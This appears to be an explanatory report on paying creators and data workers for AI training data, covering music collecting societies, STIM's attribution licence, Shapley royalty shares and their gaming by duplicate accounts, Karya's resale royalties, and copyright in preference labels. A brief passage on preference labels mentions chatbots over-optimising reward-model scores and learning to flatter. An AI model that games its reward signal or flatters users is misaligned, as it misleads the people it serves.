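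ASCAP (2014) told the Copyright Office that its decree requires it to license all its works to anyone who asks in writing. If the two sides can't agree on a fee, a federal court sets it. ASCAP argued that digital services exploit these rules at songwriters' expense, and that the government should update the decrees or abolish them. A seller who can't refuse to sell does have less bargaining power, but buyers also bargain collectively. Radio stations negotiate through a joint committee, which agreed to a higher ASCAP rate in 2025, according to Radio Ink's *ASCAP Posts Record Results For 2025 After RMLC Settlement*.

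The decrees don't cover SESAC, Global Music Rights (GMR) or other, newer societies. In 2015 the Copyright Office warned that this difference could create "unwarranted competitive imbalance and opportunities for regulatory arbitrage". The U.S. Copyright Office (2025) reported to Congress on more than 5,000 comments about the societies, in which many businesses said this had happened. Several songwriters often own parts of the same song and may belong to different societies, so a station may need a licence from each society to play it. Broadcasters complained that when writers moved to a fourth society, stations had to buy a fourth licence for songs they could already play, and that the first three societies didn't lower their prices.

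ASCAP replies that competition between societies is good for songwriters, and that businesses can avoid a society's fee by not playing its songs. To do that, businesses need to know which society represents each song. ASCAP and BMI run a shared database called Songview, and SESAC and GMR agreed in 2025 to add their songs. Bars and restaurants under 3,750 square feet, and shops under 2,000, don't need a licence to play music from radio and television.

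### Who gets the money

ASCAP has 1.1 million members, according to Music Business Worldwide's *ASCAP paid out a record $1.76bn to songwriters and publishers in 2025*. Dividing that year's $1.759 billion equally would give each member about $1,600, but the published totals don't show how evenly the money was divided, so the average is a poor guide to what a typical member received. If the top 1% received half the money, for instance, they would average about $80,000 and everyone else about $800.

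The evidence about who may be left out is better. In an unpublished study included in the Copyright Office's summary, the National Independent Venue Association found that performers at small venues had written 94% of the songs they played. Many of those performers don't belong to any society. Sound Music Cities estimates from surveys that 45% to 60% of local musicians and other creative workers in American cities don't either. The venue association has an interest in paying lower fees, and writers who haven't joined ASCAP can't expect it to pay them. Still, if these figures are roughly right, many small venues pay for blanket licences that bring little money to the people who perform there.

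Members of a collecting society don't always receive the money their performances generate. Techdirt's *How ASCAP Takes Money From Successful Indie Artists* recounts an older complaint by the cellist Zoë Keating, who found that money from concerts like hers went to some of the biggest artists in the world. ASCAP gave separate cash awards to writers whose performances its surveys missed, but Keating thought the programme resembled a lottery. The awards returned some money, but writers had to know about them, and Keating learned of them by accident.

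Critics of the societies often complain both that payments are inaccurate and that a few people receive most of the money. These problems need different remedies. Better reports from venues could fix much of the inaccuracy Keating complained about. But even with perfect records, a society would pay most of its money to a few people if audiences mostly listened to their songs. To change that, it would have to pay for something other than use, as the session musicians' fund partly does, or set a minimum for every writer. Either way, the writers of the most popular songs would receive less and might move to another society if they could.

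## Paying contributors by their influence on an AI model

A streaming service can count how often people play a song. But when an AI model trained on that song generates a new one, nobody plays the original, so a collecting society that wants to pay by use has to estimate how much each training song influenced the result. Researchers call this attribution. In principle, it could also work for preference labels, and an AI company could pay contributors for their labels' effect on the model instead of for their hours. Music companies have already begun to base payments on attribution.

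### The Swedish licence

In September 2025 STIM, a Swedish society for more than 100,000 songwriters, composers and publishers, announced a licence with Songfox, a Stockholm start-up whose users generate covers and new songs. CISAC's *STIM launches world's first collective AI music licence* describes it as the first licence between a music rights society and an AI company. Desmarais (2025) reported for Euronews that Songfox has to use technology from another company, Sureel, to trace what it generates back to the human works behind it.

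The first version of STIM's licence covers a small catalogue, limited to works whose songwriters and publishers STIM had asked individually, starting with recordings from Cora Music, its subscription music service. In May 2026 STIM's members voted to create a separate category for AI rights. STIM (2026) now manages these rights for every member who doesn't withdraw them, but it can license a song to an AI company only after the creator has approved that song.

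According to *Generating Music, Paying Musicians*, an AI company owes a licence fee that depends on the number of works, the size of its business and other factors, plus unspecified shares of the revenue from the model and from the music people make with it. The fee covers one version of a model. STIM's *License for AI services* requires a new licence if the company retrains the model or trains it further, so rights holders are paid again when their music is reused, even if nobody measures the music's influence on the model.

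STIM divides the money in different ways:

| What the AI company pays for | How STIM divides the money |
|---|---|
| Training the model | Equally among all the works in the licence |
| Generated music | By each work's estimated influence on it |
| Generated music, where attribution is unreliable | By how the AI service used each work in training |

Suppose the licence covers 1,000 songs, and an AI company pays $10,000 for training and $10,000 from generated music. Every song earns $10 from the training payment. A song that Sureel credits with 5% of the influence on that month's output earns another $500, and a song with no measurable influence earns nothing more.

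Sureel's software has to run while a model is being trained, so it can't measure influence in a model that was trained without it. According to a patent that *Generating Music, Paying Musicians* cites, the software learns "static attribution vectors", sets of numbers that later help it calculate each training example's percentage of influence on an output. STIM calls the technology "relatively new and untested" and requires monthly analyses to evaluate it.

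*Generating Music, Paying Musicians* noted that the licence was too new for there to be any examples of payments. STIM's explanations of the licence give rules for dividing the money but no amounts, so it is hard to tell whether a songwriter would notice the income.

### Sureel's new owner and other licences

STIM's launch statement described Sureel's role as "neutral, third-party attribution". On June 10, 2026, Warner Music Group, one of the three largest record companies, agreed to buy Sureel, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Warner Music Group acquires Sureel AI*. Sureel says it will remain a standalone platform for the whole industry. But if a model trains on songs from Warner and from independent musicians, a Warner subsidiary would be estimating each song's influence, and a higher estimate for Warner's songs would mean less money for the independent musicians. They would have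 good reason to want an outside audit.

The purchase hasn't deterred everyone. In July 2026 Sureel AI and Symphonic Distribution announced that independent artists distributed by Symphonic could opt in to AI licensing, with payments "tied to measurable contribution". In November Symphonic made a training deal with another AI company, Sonilo, though Hypebot's *AI Companies Want Independent Music. This Time, They're Asking Permission* (2026) reports that questions remain about royalties and consent. The Canadian society SOCAN has chosen a different supplier, Musical AI, which estimates the influence of songs and recordings separately. Hypebot's *SOCAN and Musical AI to Track (and Eventually Pay) Creators* (2026) stresses that the partnership doesn't yet include a royalty system.

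Other licences don't measure influence, or at least set the size of the payment pool first. The German society GEMA introduced its licensing model in September 2024, a year before STIM's deal. GEMA asks for 30% of an AI provider's net income, with a minimum payment that depends on how much music the service generates, according to its *Two components*. LANDR, a music distributor, promises musicians 20% of the proceeds from tools trained on their songs. It splits the money by how much each person contributed to the dataset, according to Water & Music's *How music AI attribution actually works*.

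LANDR had signed up more than 30,000 artists by July 2026 and planned its first payouts for later that month, according to AudioTechnology's *Next Phase for Fair AI* (2026). If a tool earned $1 million, 20% of that would average less than $7 per artist. LANDR also announced $1 million in advances for musicians who want some money immediately and a share of later income.

The largest sums will probably come from private deals. Warner's chief executive told staff that its artists and songwriters would share in revenue from more than two million paying subscribers of the song generator Suno (Axios' *Warner Music CEO says "creation-based" revenue for artists and songwriters*, 2026). Warner expects its AI licences to add materially to its subscription revenue in the financial year that began in October 2026 (Music Business Worldwide's *Warner Music expects AI music deals to boost subscription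 streaming revenue*).

Session musicians may not get any of the money from AI licensing. In June 2026 the American Federation of Musicians sued Warner and Universal, alleging that the companies had licensed its members' recordings for AI without paying or crediting the musicians. Planet Money's *The grueling fight over who profits from AI music* (2026) reports that both companies have asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that their labour agreement doesn't cover payment for AI. Session musicians are in much the same position as people who label data for a vendor, because somebody else owns the finished product and negotiates its price. Even a perfect estimate of a recording's influence on a model wouldn't determine what share of the money the musicians should get.

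### The Shapley Royalty Share

Sureel's technology is proprietary, but researchers have published methods that outsiders can examine. Wang, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *An Economic Solution to Copyright Challenges of Generative AI*, propose the Shapley Royalty Share. They start with an output, such as a song or picture that a user has paid for, and ask how likely a model would have been to generate exactly that output if it had trained on only some of the owners' data. The value of a group *S* of owners is

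$$v(S) = \log_2 \frac{\text{probability of the output after training on } S\text{'s data}}{\text{probability of the output without any owner's data}}$$

With a base-2 logarithm, the result is in bits. Data that make the output twice as likely contribute one bit, and data that make it eight times as likely contribute three.

An owner's contribution depends on whose data the model already has. The Shapley value, from cooperative game theory, handles this by imagining that the owners join one at a time, recording how much each adds on arrival, and averaging over every possible order. Wang and colleagues then pay each owner in proportion:

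$$\text{owner's share} = \frac{\text{owner's Shapley value}}{\text{sum of all owners' Shapley values}}$$

They count a negative Shapley value as zero, so nobody has to pay because their data made the output less likely.

Suppose A and B own identical catalogues. Either one makes a certain song 64 times as likely, which is worth 6 bits, and having both is no better than having one. C owns a different catalogue that makes the song eight times as likely, worth 3 bits. All three together make it 512 times as likely, for a total of 9 bits. There are six orders in which they could join:

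| Order | A adds | B adds | C adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 6 | 0 | 3 |
| A, C, B | 6 | 0 | 3 |
| B, A, C | 0 | 6 | 3 |
| B, C, A | 0 | 6 | 3 |
| C, A, B | 6 | 0 | 3 |
| C, B, A | 0 | 6 | 3 |
| **Average** | **3** | **3** | **3** |

If the pool is $9, each owner receives $3. C's music has half the effect of A's, but C earns the same amount because A's music is also available from B.

A simpler method, leave-one-out, removes one owner's data and measures how much worse the model becomes. It would pay neither A nor B, because their catalogues are identical and removing one leaves the other in place. Wang and colleagues reject it partly because duplicated data are common in machine learning.

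### Extra accounts and copied data

The Shapley value is open to a simple fraud. If A registers a copy of the catalogue under a second account, three accounts hold the same music. Each joins before the other two in a third of all orders, so each account's average falls to 2:

| Owner | Before | After A adds a copy |
|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 4 (two accounts at 2 each) |
| B | 3 | 2 |
| C | 3 | 3 |

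With nine accounts, A would receive 5.4 and B only 0.6. C would lose nothing, because the fraud takes money only from people whose work resembles the copied data. A streaming fraudster takes a little from everyone in a shared pool, whereas A takes a lot from B, who would probably notice and might start copying too.

*Faithful Group Shapley Value* (Lee, Tang and colleagues, 2025) addresses a related trick that requires no copying. In a "shell company attack", an owner splits a collection between several accounts. Suppose A and B each own two of four different, equally useful songs. One song is worth 8, any two are worth 10, any three are worth 11, and all four are worth 12. With one account each, A and B both receive 6. If B moves one song to a second account, B's two accounts receive 3.5 each, or 7 in total, and A receives 5, although the model has trained on the same songs.

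Splitting a collection between two accounts works because a small collection is worth most when it arrives early, and an owner with two accounts has two chances to be early. Lee and colleagues prove that splitting increases the owner's pay on average whenever each extra item adds less value than the one before and these drops keep getting smaller. The value of extra data in machine learning often follows this pattern.

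Lee and colleagues correct this by calculating a Shapley value for each item and adding up the values of the items each owner holds. In the example, each song is worth 3, so A and B receive 6 each however many accounts they open. Lee and colleagues prove that this is the only rule that meets their conditions for fairness, one of which is that an owner's payment must not change when other people regroup their data.

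The correction doesn't stop copying. If A uploads a second copy of a catalogue, the copy counts as new items, and A still receives 4 while B receives 2. Lee and colleagues treat this "copier attack" as a separate problem that earlier research has studied. A society could look for duplicate recordings, but would then have to find out whether A and B both had rights to the music or one had taken it from the other. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that an owner could also pad a collection with public-domain or AI-generated pictures to raise its value, but assume for now that owners are honest.

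### The cost of measuring influence

To calculate the shares exactly, a company must train a separate model for every combination of owners. Three owners require eight models, including one trained without any of their data. Ten owners require 1,024, and 20 require more than a million. With 1,000 songwriters, the number of models would have over 300 digits.

After that, individual outputs are fairly cheap. The company can save the models and calculate how likely each one was to generate a new song, without training anything again. Wang and colleagues suggest several further savings:

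- The company can train a base model once on unlicensed public material, then fine-tune it on different combinations of the owners' data. Their own experiments do this.
- It can try a random sample of joining orders instead of all of them.
- It can calculate shares for a small fraction of transactions and apply the result to all its revenue.
- It can estimate each owner's contribution during a single training run, a method called In-Run Data Shapley.

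Sampling also adds errors. In the example with A, B and C, A adds either 6 or nothing, depending on the order. An average over 100 random orders would typically miss the true value of 3 by about 0.3, so A's payment could easily be 10% too high or too low. A record company with thousands of songs may be able to tolerate this because the errors partly cancel out, but it would be harder for someone with a single source of income.

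Paying for each item separately takes even more computation. With Lee and colleagues' faster algorithm, the number of model evaluations grows roughly in proportion to the number of items, apart from some logarithmic factors. If individual estimates were just added up, it would grow with the square of the number of items, so ten times as many songs would take about 100 times as many evaluations instead of a little over ten. Even with the faster algorithm, a dataset of 40,000 items could require tens of thousands of trained models. Wang and colleagues think their scheme would work best with a handful of owners, each with enough data to make a clear difference.

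### How far to trust the estimates

Wang and colleagues tested the Shapley Royalty Share on cases where the right answer was fairly obvious. They fine-tuned an image model on combinations of paintings by Van Gogh, Monet, Picasso and Rembrandt, and found that an artist's share was highest for pictures in that artist's style. When a request mixed styles, the method split the credit between those artists. It also gave sensible results for brand logos, and in a test on photographs it correctly ranked aquarium fish, other fish, aquatic mammals and furniture by their relevance to a picture of an aquarium fish.

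A similar test on text used a language model with 410 million parameters, about a thousandth the size of Llama 3.1 405B. For a medical abstract about how the spine moves during walking, a collection of medical abstracts had the highest value, followed by full medical papers. Wikipedia added a little. Proceedings of the European Parliament, much of which is in foreign languages, had a negative value.

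These results show that the method can rank a few very different collections. But payments depend on the size of each share, and the results don't confirm that an artist credited with 40% of a picture should have had 40% rather than 25%. Training is also partly random, and Wang and colleagues warn that very small data sources would receive shares that are "minimal and potentially noisy".

Because the shares always add up to 100%, the four owners would divide the whole pool even for a picture to which they had contributed almost nothing. When the researchers asked for images unrelated to any of the owners' work, the shares came out nearly equal. The researchers regard this as a sign that the method avoids lopsided payments, but it would still pay out the whole pool. A company could fix this by making the size of the pool depend on the total value of the licensed data.

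There is less evidence for large music models. *Attribution-by-design* (2025) argues that existing methods are limited because most try to infer influence after the fact, for example by measuring how similar an output is to the training data. Similarity does not prove influence, because two songs can sound alike when both draw on a third. The paper instead proposes building attribution into how a system generates music.

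Researchers at Sony are more optimistic about working backwards. They use unlearning, which changes a model as though it had forgotten something, and examine what else changes. Sony AI's *Protecting Creators' Rights in the Age of AI* reports that the method scales to a large text-to-music model trained on many styles. This is useful progress, but a method that scales can still give the wrong percentages. The most direct check would be to retrain the model without a song and see what changes, but these methods exist to avoid that expense.

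The law firm Venable's *Attribution, Compensation, and Economics* (2026) argues that attribution only has to be "fit-for-purpose", not certain, since music royalties already depend on samples and proxies. This standard is reasonable for dividing money among people who have already made their songs, because a rough estimate can still send most of the money to the right people. But a payment meant to make annotators more careful has to be accurate enough that they expect careful work to raise their pay.

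### When the data are preference labels

A music model can imitate a song directly, whereas a preference label usually affects a chatbot only through the reward model. To measure the effect of a group of labels, a company would have to train a reward model without them, repeat reinforcement learning with the new scores, and compare the two chatbots. Direct preference optimisation removes the need for a separate reward model, but the company would still have to train a new chatbot for every combination of contributors it wanted to test. It could instead retrain only the reward model, which takes less computation, and assume that better scores lead to a better chatbot. That assumption won't always hold, because chatbots can over-optimise the scores.

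The Shapley Royalty Share would also reward the wrong thing, because it measures how much somebody's data raised the chance of an output, whether or not the output was any good. This makes some sense for a song that a customer chose to pay for. But if a contributor always preferred flattering answers and the chatbot learned to flatter, the contributor would earn a royalty whenever it did. The contractor who told Cox about deliberately picking the worst answer would also earn royalties if the sabotage worked. People who test a chatbot for dangerous behaviour might earn very little, because most of their work affects how it responds to requests that few users make.

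A company could replace likelihood with a measure of quality, such as how often the reward model agrees with experts on a set of comparisons. Random clicks would then be worth about nothing on average, and sabotage would have a negative value. But the company would need trusted answers, as it does for test questions, and it could use those answers to check contributors directly for far less money. Unlike test questions, attribution would also show whether the model learned something from a contributor's labels that it didn't learn from anyone else's. For example, the first hundred careful labels on drug interactions may be worth much more than another hundred on tone.

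The main difficulty is that each label does so little. Suppose 40,000 labels raise a reward model's accuracy from 50% to 80%, and retraining it on the same labels moves the result by about half a point from one run to the next. An average label then adds 0.00075 points. The table shows how often a company would have to train the model both with and without someone's labels before their average effect was as large as the remaining noise:

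| Whose labels the company removes | Average effect | Training runs with the labels, and as many without |
|---|---|---|
| A single label | 0.00075 points | About 890,000 |
| A contributor's 40 labels | 0.03 points | About 560 |
| A contributor's 2,000 labels | 1.5 points | 1 |

The last row is too favourable. When a model already has 38,000 labels, another 2,000 usually add less than the earlier ones did on average, because they mostly repeat what it has learned. The Shapley value partly makes up for this by also counting what the labels would add to much smaller datasets, but that means training more models. Estimating contributions within a single training run avoids this, but the payments would then depend on chance details of that run, such as the order in which the labels were used.

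Attribution is therefore more plausible for a contributor with thousands of labels, or for a whole vendor, than for someone who does an afternoon's work. Paying a vendor by its measured contribution might encourage it to train its annotators better and check their work more carefully, but the annotators would benefit only if the vendor passed on the money.

A music society may be able to recognise a recording that someone has uploaded twice, but two identical labels on the same pair could come from honest agreement. An AI company usually decides who judges which pair, which limits how many extra labels contributors can submit. Someone with a second account could still judge the same pairs twice and take credit from colleagues who agreed with them. Checking identities and giving each person different pairs would prevent much of this. Paying by Shapley value would also give less to people who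 agree with many others than to someone with equally useful but rarer opinions, which is the opposite of what simple agreement pay does.

Contributors would also have to trust whoever measures their influence. Under STIM's licence, an outside supplier analyses the output and STIM divides the money. AI laboratories guard their preference data and would probably be reluctant to let an outsider run software during training. If a laboratory measured influence itself, it would be estimating how much it owed, and an annotator whose royalty fell could hardly tell whether the labels had become less useful or the method had changed.

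Before promising royalties, a company could test attribution on a small reward model. It would mix repeated pairs and test questions into the work, then estimate each contributor's Shapley value in several separate training runs. Payments based on these estimates might reward care if the same people ranked highest each time and also did well on the checks. If the ranking changed from run to run, the payments would depend mostly on chance.

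## Karya: wages plus resale royalties for data workers

Karya, a non-profit based in Bengaluru, India, pays data workers a royalty that doesn't require anyone to measure their data's influence on a model. It hires people on low incomes to make data for AI companies and promises them the proceeds when it resells a dataset they made. Manu Chopra and Vivek Seshadri developed the idea at Microsoft Research and left in 2021 to run it independently. In most of the early work, people recorded themselves reading aloud sentences that an app showed them in their own language.

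### The wage, the bonus and the royalty

In 2023 a reporter for TIME visited two villages in the southern state of Karnataka, where people were recording sentences about tuberculosis in the Kannada language for a health charity. Karya offered them three payments:

| Payment | When it arrives | Amount | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wage | Within hours | About $5 an hour | Making the recordings |
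| Bonus | A few days later | 50% of the wage | Karya validating the recordings as accurate |
| Royalty | Whenever Karya resells the dataset | A share of the whole resale price | Hours the person contributed |

Chandrika, a 30-year-old teacher, received 2,570 rupees ($31.30) for about six hours' work. That was roughly what she earned in a month of teaching after bus fares. The bonus would bring her total to about $47.

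The wage may really be a piece rate. The project limited each person to 1,287 recordings. All the workers the reporter met had reached that limit, and Chandrika's payment comes to almost exactly two rupees per recording. If Karya pays by the recording, faster readers earn more per hour, and the validation bonus stops them from rushing.

Karya pays more for harder work. According to NDTV, by February 2026 it was paying $10 an hour for subtitling and up to $25 an hour for the most technical language tasks.

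### Who owns a recording, and what counts as a resale

Karya licenses its datasets to clients under its own Karya Public License. In *Workers in rural India are receiving 20 times their minimum wage* (Baliga, 2023), Karya's head of design, Nitin Jerath, explains that workers keep ownership of the data and are due another payment if, for example, Karya makes a Marathi dataset for Microsoft and later sells it to Google. Douglas (2022) calls this "perpetual ownership" in *The Future is Data (Cooperatives)*, a post on Karya's blog.

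Chopra is more cautious in Samarthya-Howard (2025), *A conversation with Manu Chopra of Karya*, where he says the communities own the datasets "in principle". An owner can ordinarily refuse a buyer or hold out for more money. Karya describes its licence as giving workers a claim on the proceeds, but doesn't mention a say over the price or the buyer. ASCAP's songwriters have some say in how it is run, because they elect half of its board.

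Chopra gives an example of how the money moves. Google pays $100 for a dataset, of which $75 on average goes to the workers and $25 covers Karya's costs. Microsoft then buys the same dataset for $100, and the workers receive all of it, because Karya has already broken even. TIME reports that Karya divides resale revenue by hours:

$$\text{worker's royalty} = \text{resale price} \times \frac{\text{worker's hours}}{\text{all contributors' hours}}$$

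A worker who reads sentences earns about $7.50 an hour, including the bonus. If that corresponds to the $75 in Chopra's example, the client pays about $10 for each hour of work. One resale at the same price would then bring Chandrika another $60, more than she earned from the first sale.

Resales should be easy to record, since Karya makes each sale itself and can check its own accounts. Karya's *Catalogue* lists 46 datasets by length, including 630 hours of Kannada questions about tuberculosis. Douglas put the usual market price of such data at $60 to $140 per hour, so one resale of that dataset might bring its contributors $38,000 to $88,000.

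However, Karya states on one of its web pages that workers earn royalties on a dataset "whenever it is used", which is much broader than whenever it is sold. Under the arrangement Chopra describes, a client could train ten models on a dataset and owe nothing after the first payment. If a client passed a copy to another company, Karya might never find out.

Karya can afford to give workers the whole resale price partly because it has donors. In 2023, grants covered the salaries of all 24 full-time employees. A commercial firm would want a share for finding the second buyer, and even ASCAP keeps about a tenth of what it collects.

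### How much workers have received

By July 2026 Karya had signed up more than 200,000 workers and paid $4.42 million in wages, an average of about $22 per worker. Some have earned far more, including Vamsi Priya from Andhra Pradesh, who has made $2,762. In 2023 Karya told TIME that workers had to give up their places to others once they had earned $1,500, and that none had yet reached that limit.

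The latest published royalty total seems to be from 2023, when Chopra told TIME that Karya had distributed $116,000 in royalties to around 4,000 people. Karya's July 2026 figures include wages but no royalties, and neither its *2023 End of the Year* (2023) nor its *2024 End of the Year Report* (2024) has a royalty total.

By that point in 2023, Karya had paid nearly $800,000 in wages to about 30,000 workers, and royalties had added about 15% to that total. Only about one worker in eight had received royalties, but those who had got $29 on average, slightly more than the average worker had earned in wages. None of the villagers TIME's reporter met had received royalties. Chopra explained that Karya had only just built up enough data to attract buyers.

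If royalties have grown in step with wages since then, they now total about $640,000. If they stopped in 2023, they amount to less than 3% of wages. *AI training data raises a worker ownership question*, an opinion article in Policy Circle by two academics at CHRIST University in Bengaluru, calls the royalty payments "thin" but gives no figure. It adds that commercial firms prefer to buy data outright because tracking continuing claims is a burden.

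Royalties may also lag behind wages because some of Karya's data is free. Its largest project, Vaani, recorded Indian dialects from about 48,000 workers, close to a quarter of everyone Karya has ever signed up. Karya's *End of The Year 2025* (2025) described a plan to release the data openly, and Karya has since announced that it is open-source. This should help speakers of neglected dialects get software that works in their dialects, but a company has no reason to buy a dataset it can download free.

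Small royalties are normal in data deals. In *A Sustainable AI Economy Needs Data Deals That Work for Generators*, Jia, Oala and colleagues (2026) analysed 73 public deals and found that documented royalties to creators round to zero. They also found that many deals have secret terms, so some creators may be receiving undisclosed payments.

### Does the arrangement produce better data?

Kalika Bali, a linguist at Microsoft Research, told TIME that the data she gets from Karya typically has an error rate below 1%, which she almost never sees elsewhere and credits to the wages. Jerath also thinks fair pay seems to improve quality, and Seshadri makes the same claim in BMZ's *Can data work be fair for all, Mr. Seshadri?*

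Jerath and Seshadri work for Karya, and Bali is an unpaid member of its oversight board, although she also uses the data and would notice if it were bad. The larger problem is that Karya's workers differ from other data workers in several ways, any of which could explain an error rate below 1%. They get a high wage, a bonus for accuracy and the promise of a royalty. They also read aloud in their mother tongue, which is hard to do badly, and Karya checks the recordings before delivery.

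Earlier research doesn't separate them either. Douglas cites studies in which low-income participants produced data of similar quality to university students'. One of these, *Exploring Crowdsourced Work in Low-Resource Settings* (Chopra, Medhi Thies and colleagues, 2019), measured how accurately people in rural India could type up handwritten Hindi and Marathi words. It is useful evidence that people with little experience of computers can do careful work, but it didn't compare ways to pay them. Karya also took part in a randomised trial with 1,670 households in West Bengal, which found that flexible work from home tripled the share of women who took a job, but the trial wasn't about the quality of their work.

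The bonus is the most likely of the three payments to have improved accuracy, because it is the only one that depends on it. Failing validation would have cost Chandrika about $16. This explanation fits the Mechanical Turk experiments, in which quality bonuses improved work when workers could do better by trying harder.

The royalty gives an individual almost no financial reason to take care. Suppose 1,000 people contribute equal hours to a dataset, and one of them reads so carefully that the resale price rises by $20. That person's share of the increase is two cents. Because royalties are divided by hours, a careless reader whose recordings barely pass validation also earns as much as a careful one for the same hours. A royalty might still make people feel ownership of the work or bring them back for the next project, but most of Karya's workers in 2023 had never received one. Karya could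 test for these effects by promising royalties to some groups and not to others.

### Cheap for the buyer

Milagros Miceli, a researcher who studies data work, objects that Karya's price is still low for such rich buyers. Chopra's account supports her. He says Google's dataset is "priced so low at $100" because Karya expects to sell it several times. The first buyer gets the discount immediately, but the workers make up the difference only if Karya resells the dataset.

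By 2023 few had. At Chopra's split, $800,000 in wages implies about $1.07 million in first sales. The $116,000 in royalties therefore means resales had brought in about 11 cents for every dollar of first sales. A client apparently pays $10 an hour for Karya's simplest work, less than the $16 an hour that Mercor offered its contractors on Nova, before any markup by Mercor.

Karya responds that its workers' alternatives are much worse. Chopra visited a data company in Mumbai where men labelled images for 30 rupees an hour, less than $0.40. He estimates that the market rate for their data was ten times that or more. Karya's minimum pay is nearly 20 times the Indian minimum wage. He points out that for-profit firms also resell datasets, but keep all the money.

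Seshadri compares data to a software subscription, which customers keep paying for as long as it is useful. In an interview with Jamali (2023), *How one company hopes to alleviate poverty in India with “ethical data”*, he says that Karya would rather fail than survive by exploiting people.

Both sides have a point, because a wage can greatly increase a villager's monthly income and still be a trivial cost to Google. It is uncertain whether Karya could charge more. In 2023 Chopra said a shortage of work, not workers, limited its growth, and Douglas admits that lower prices and ethical wages don't necessarily persuade technology companies to buy. If Karya had charged more, it might have paid workers better but employed fewer of them.

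Some community licences require something other than payment. The Indian legal group SFLC.in and two partners published a *Draft of Open Data License for Consultation*, prompted partly by volunteers' work on Telugu speech data. Anyone who uses the data would have to keep it from becoming proprietary and contribute something back to the community. A developer could presumably do that by sharing improved data, which might benefit every Telugu speaker without paying any of them. *Addressing Inequitable Openness in Licences for Sharing African Data and Datasets* (Okorie and Omino, 2025) proposes the Nwulite Obodo licence as a fairer way to share African datasets than the standard open licences. Unlike the Indian draft, Karya's scheme entitles particular people to money in proportion to their work.

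### Why speech is easier to resell than preferences

A recording of someone reading a Kannada sentence is useful to any company that wants software to understand Kannada, and it will still be useful in five years. Chopra says hardly any clients ask for exclusive rights to data in Indian languages, because "nobody wants to own the building blocks". He expects that to change as the work becomes more specialised.

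Preference labels are specialised. Each one compares particular answers, often from the client's own model, under the client's own instructions, and may lose much of its value when the next model stops making the same mistakes. Other developers can learn from old labels, and researchers still use the comparisons in HH-RLHF, but Anthropic released that dataset for free. The leading laboratories keep most of their preference data to themselves, so workers would rarely earn resale royalties, even if a laboratory used the same labels in one model after another.

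Karya's workers now do RLHF tasks as well as make recordings, and in a project with Anthropic they judge the quality of Claude's answers in seven Indian languages. Those judgements would be much less useful to another buyer, such as Microsoft, than a Kannada speech dataset. Karya's description of the project doesn't mention royalties.

A client can also pay for exclusive rights, which rule out resale. Chopra says these might cost ten times the ordinary price, or $1,000 instead of $100 in his example. If Karya still needed only $25 for its costs, the workers would get $975 at once. A non-exclusive dataset would have to be resold nine times to pay them as much. For people who label preferences for a single laboratory, a share of that higher first price would be worth far more than a right to resale royalties, because the contract forbids resale.

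## Which parts of the music model fit preference data

Karya can promise a royalty because several companies may want the same recording. A music collecting society depends on more than repeat sales. Its members own something that businesses need permission to use. The society knows who made each work, can count or estimate its use, and bargains with buyers who would struggle to do without it. Annotators have few of these advantages:

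| Feature | Songwriters | Session musicians | Karya's speakers | Annotators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right to charge for the work | Copyright in the song, often shared with a publisher | Usually none, but US law reserves a share of webcasting royalties | A claim on resale income under Karya's licence | Usually none, because they sign their rights away |
| Countable use | Plays | Plays | Resales | Training runs, which only the AI company can see |
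| Identifiable contribution | A registered song | A part on a recording, if somebody listed the players | Hours of speech | A record of who made each label, but not of its effect on the model |
| Ease of replacement | Hard, because a station that wants a hit needs that song | Easy before the session, hard afterwards | Fairly easy | Easy for general work, harder for expert work |
| Bargaining power | A society with millions of songs | A union | Karya negotiates for them | Little, under a standard contract |

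Annotators are more like session musicians than songwriters, although a recording can stay in demand much longer than a preference label.

People who write rubrics are closer to songwriters, because a company can count the answers it grades with a rubric, much as a streaming service counts plays. But a royalty per use would pay far more for a vague criterion such as "the answer is polite", which applies to almost every prompt, than for a precise one about drug doses.

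A larger problem is that annotators are easy to replace. Outlier advertises more than 900,000 verified experts in 52 countries. If 1,000 of them refused a project, it would still have 99.9% of its list, although many of those people may be inactive or unqualified for the work. A radio station couldn't replace ASCAP's catalogue so easily. A songwriter can also stop future plays by withdrawing a song, but an AI feedback company keeps years of an annotator's labels after they quit.

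### Can anyone own a preference label?

American copyright law protects original expression. According to *Copyright Developments in the Law*, a chapter in the Harvard Law Review, a work has to come from its author and contain some "spark" of creativity. The editor of an anthology can own the order of the stories, for example, but nobody can own a list in an obvious order.

A demonstration should pass this test easily, because anyone who writes a reply to the nervous speaker chooses what to say, in what order and in what tone. An annotator who clicks on the warmer of two replies has expressed almost nothing that copyright could protect. Courts also apply the merger doctrine, which denies protection when an idea can be expressed in only a few ways, and there are very few ways to record a preference for one reply over another.

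One argument for copyright in preference labels comes from CDN v. Kapes (1999), in which a federal appeals court held that copyright protected a newsletter's estimated prices for collectible coins because its staff had used judgement to arrive at them. Annotators also use judgement, but they usually choose between two options, while the newsletter chose each price from a wide range. A large collection of labels might qualify for copyright because of its selection or arrangement, but the company, rather than the annotators, normally decides which pairs to include.

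A recent case about legal research gives a better idea of the legal status of written feedback. Ross Intelligence, a start-up, wanted to train its software on Westlaw, Thomson Reuters's database. Skadden's *Court Reverses Itself in AI Training Data Case* (2025) explains that Thomson Reuters refused to license the material, so Ross bought question-and-answer pairs that another company had derived from Westlaw's headnotes, which are short summaries of the legal points in court decisions. The pairs were much like demonstrations, since somebody had written them for a machine to learn from.

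On September 29, 2026, Thomson Reuters won on appeal. In *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. ROSS Intelligence Inc*, Montgomery-Reeves (2026) held for a three-judge panel that the headnotes were original enough for copyright. She also held that Ross's use of them wasn't fair, because Ross meant to compete directly with Westlaw and used the material for a very similar purpose. Law360's *3rd Circ. Affirms Thomson Reuters' Westlaw AI Copyright Win* calls this the first American appeals ruling on whether training AI can be fair use.

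Westlaw's editors write headnotes under precise guidelines, with a limit of 800 characters where possible. ABA Journal quotes the trial judge's view that an editor can be creative by "distilling, synthesizing or explaining" part of a court's opinion. Many annotators work under similar constraints, and a good critique does much the same with a chatbot's answer, so strict instructions needn't prevent copyright in their prose.

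Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) argues that the court got the merger doctrine wrong. If that is right, annotators would also have trouble claiming copyright in a one-line correction, because there are few ways to write that an answer gives the wrong date.

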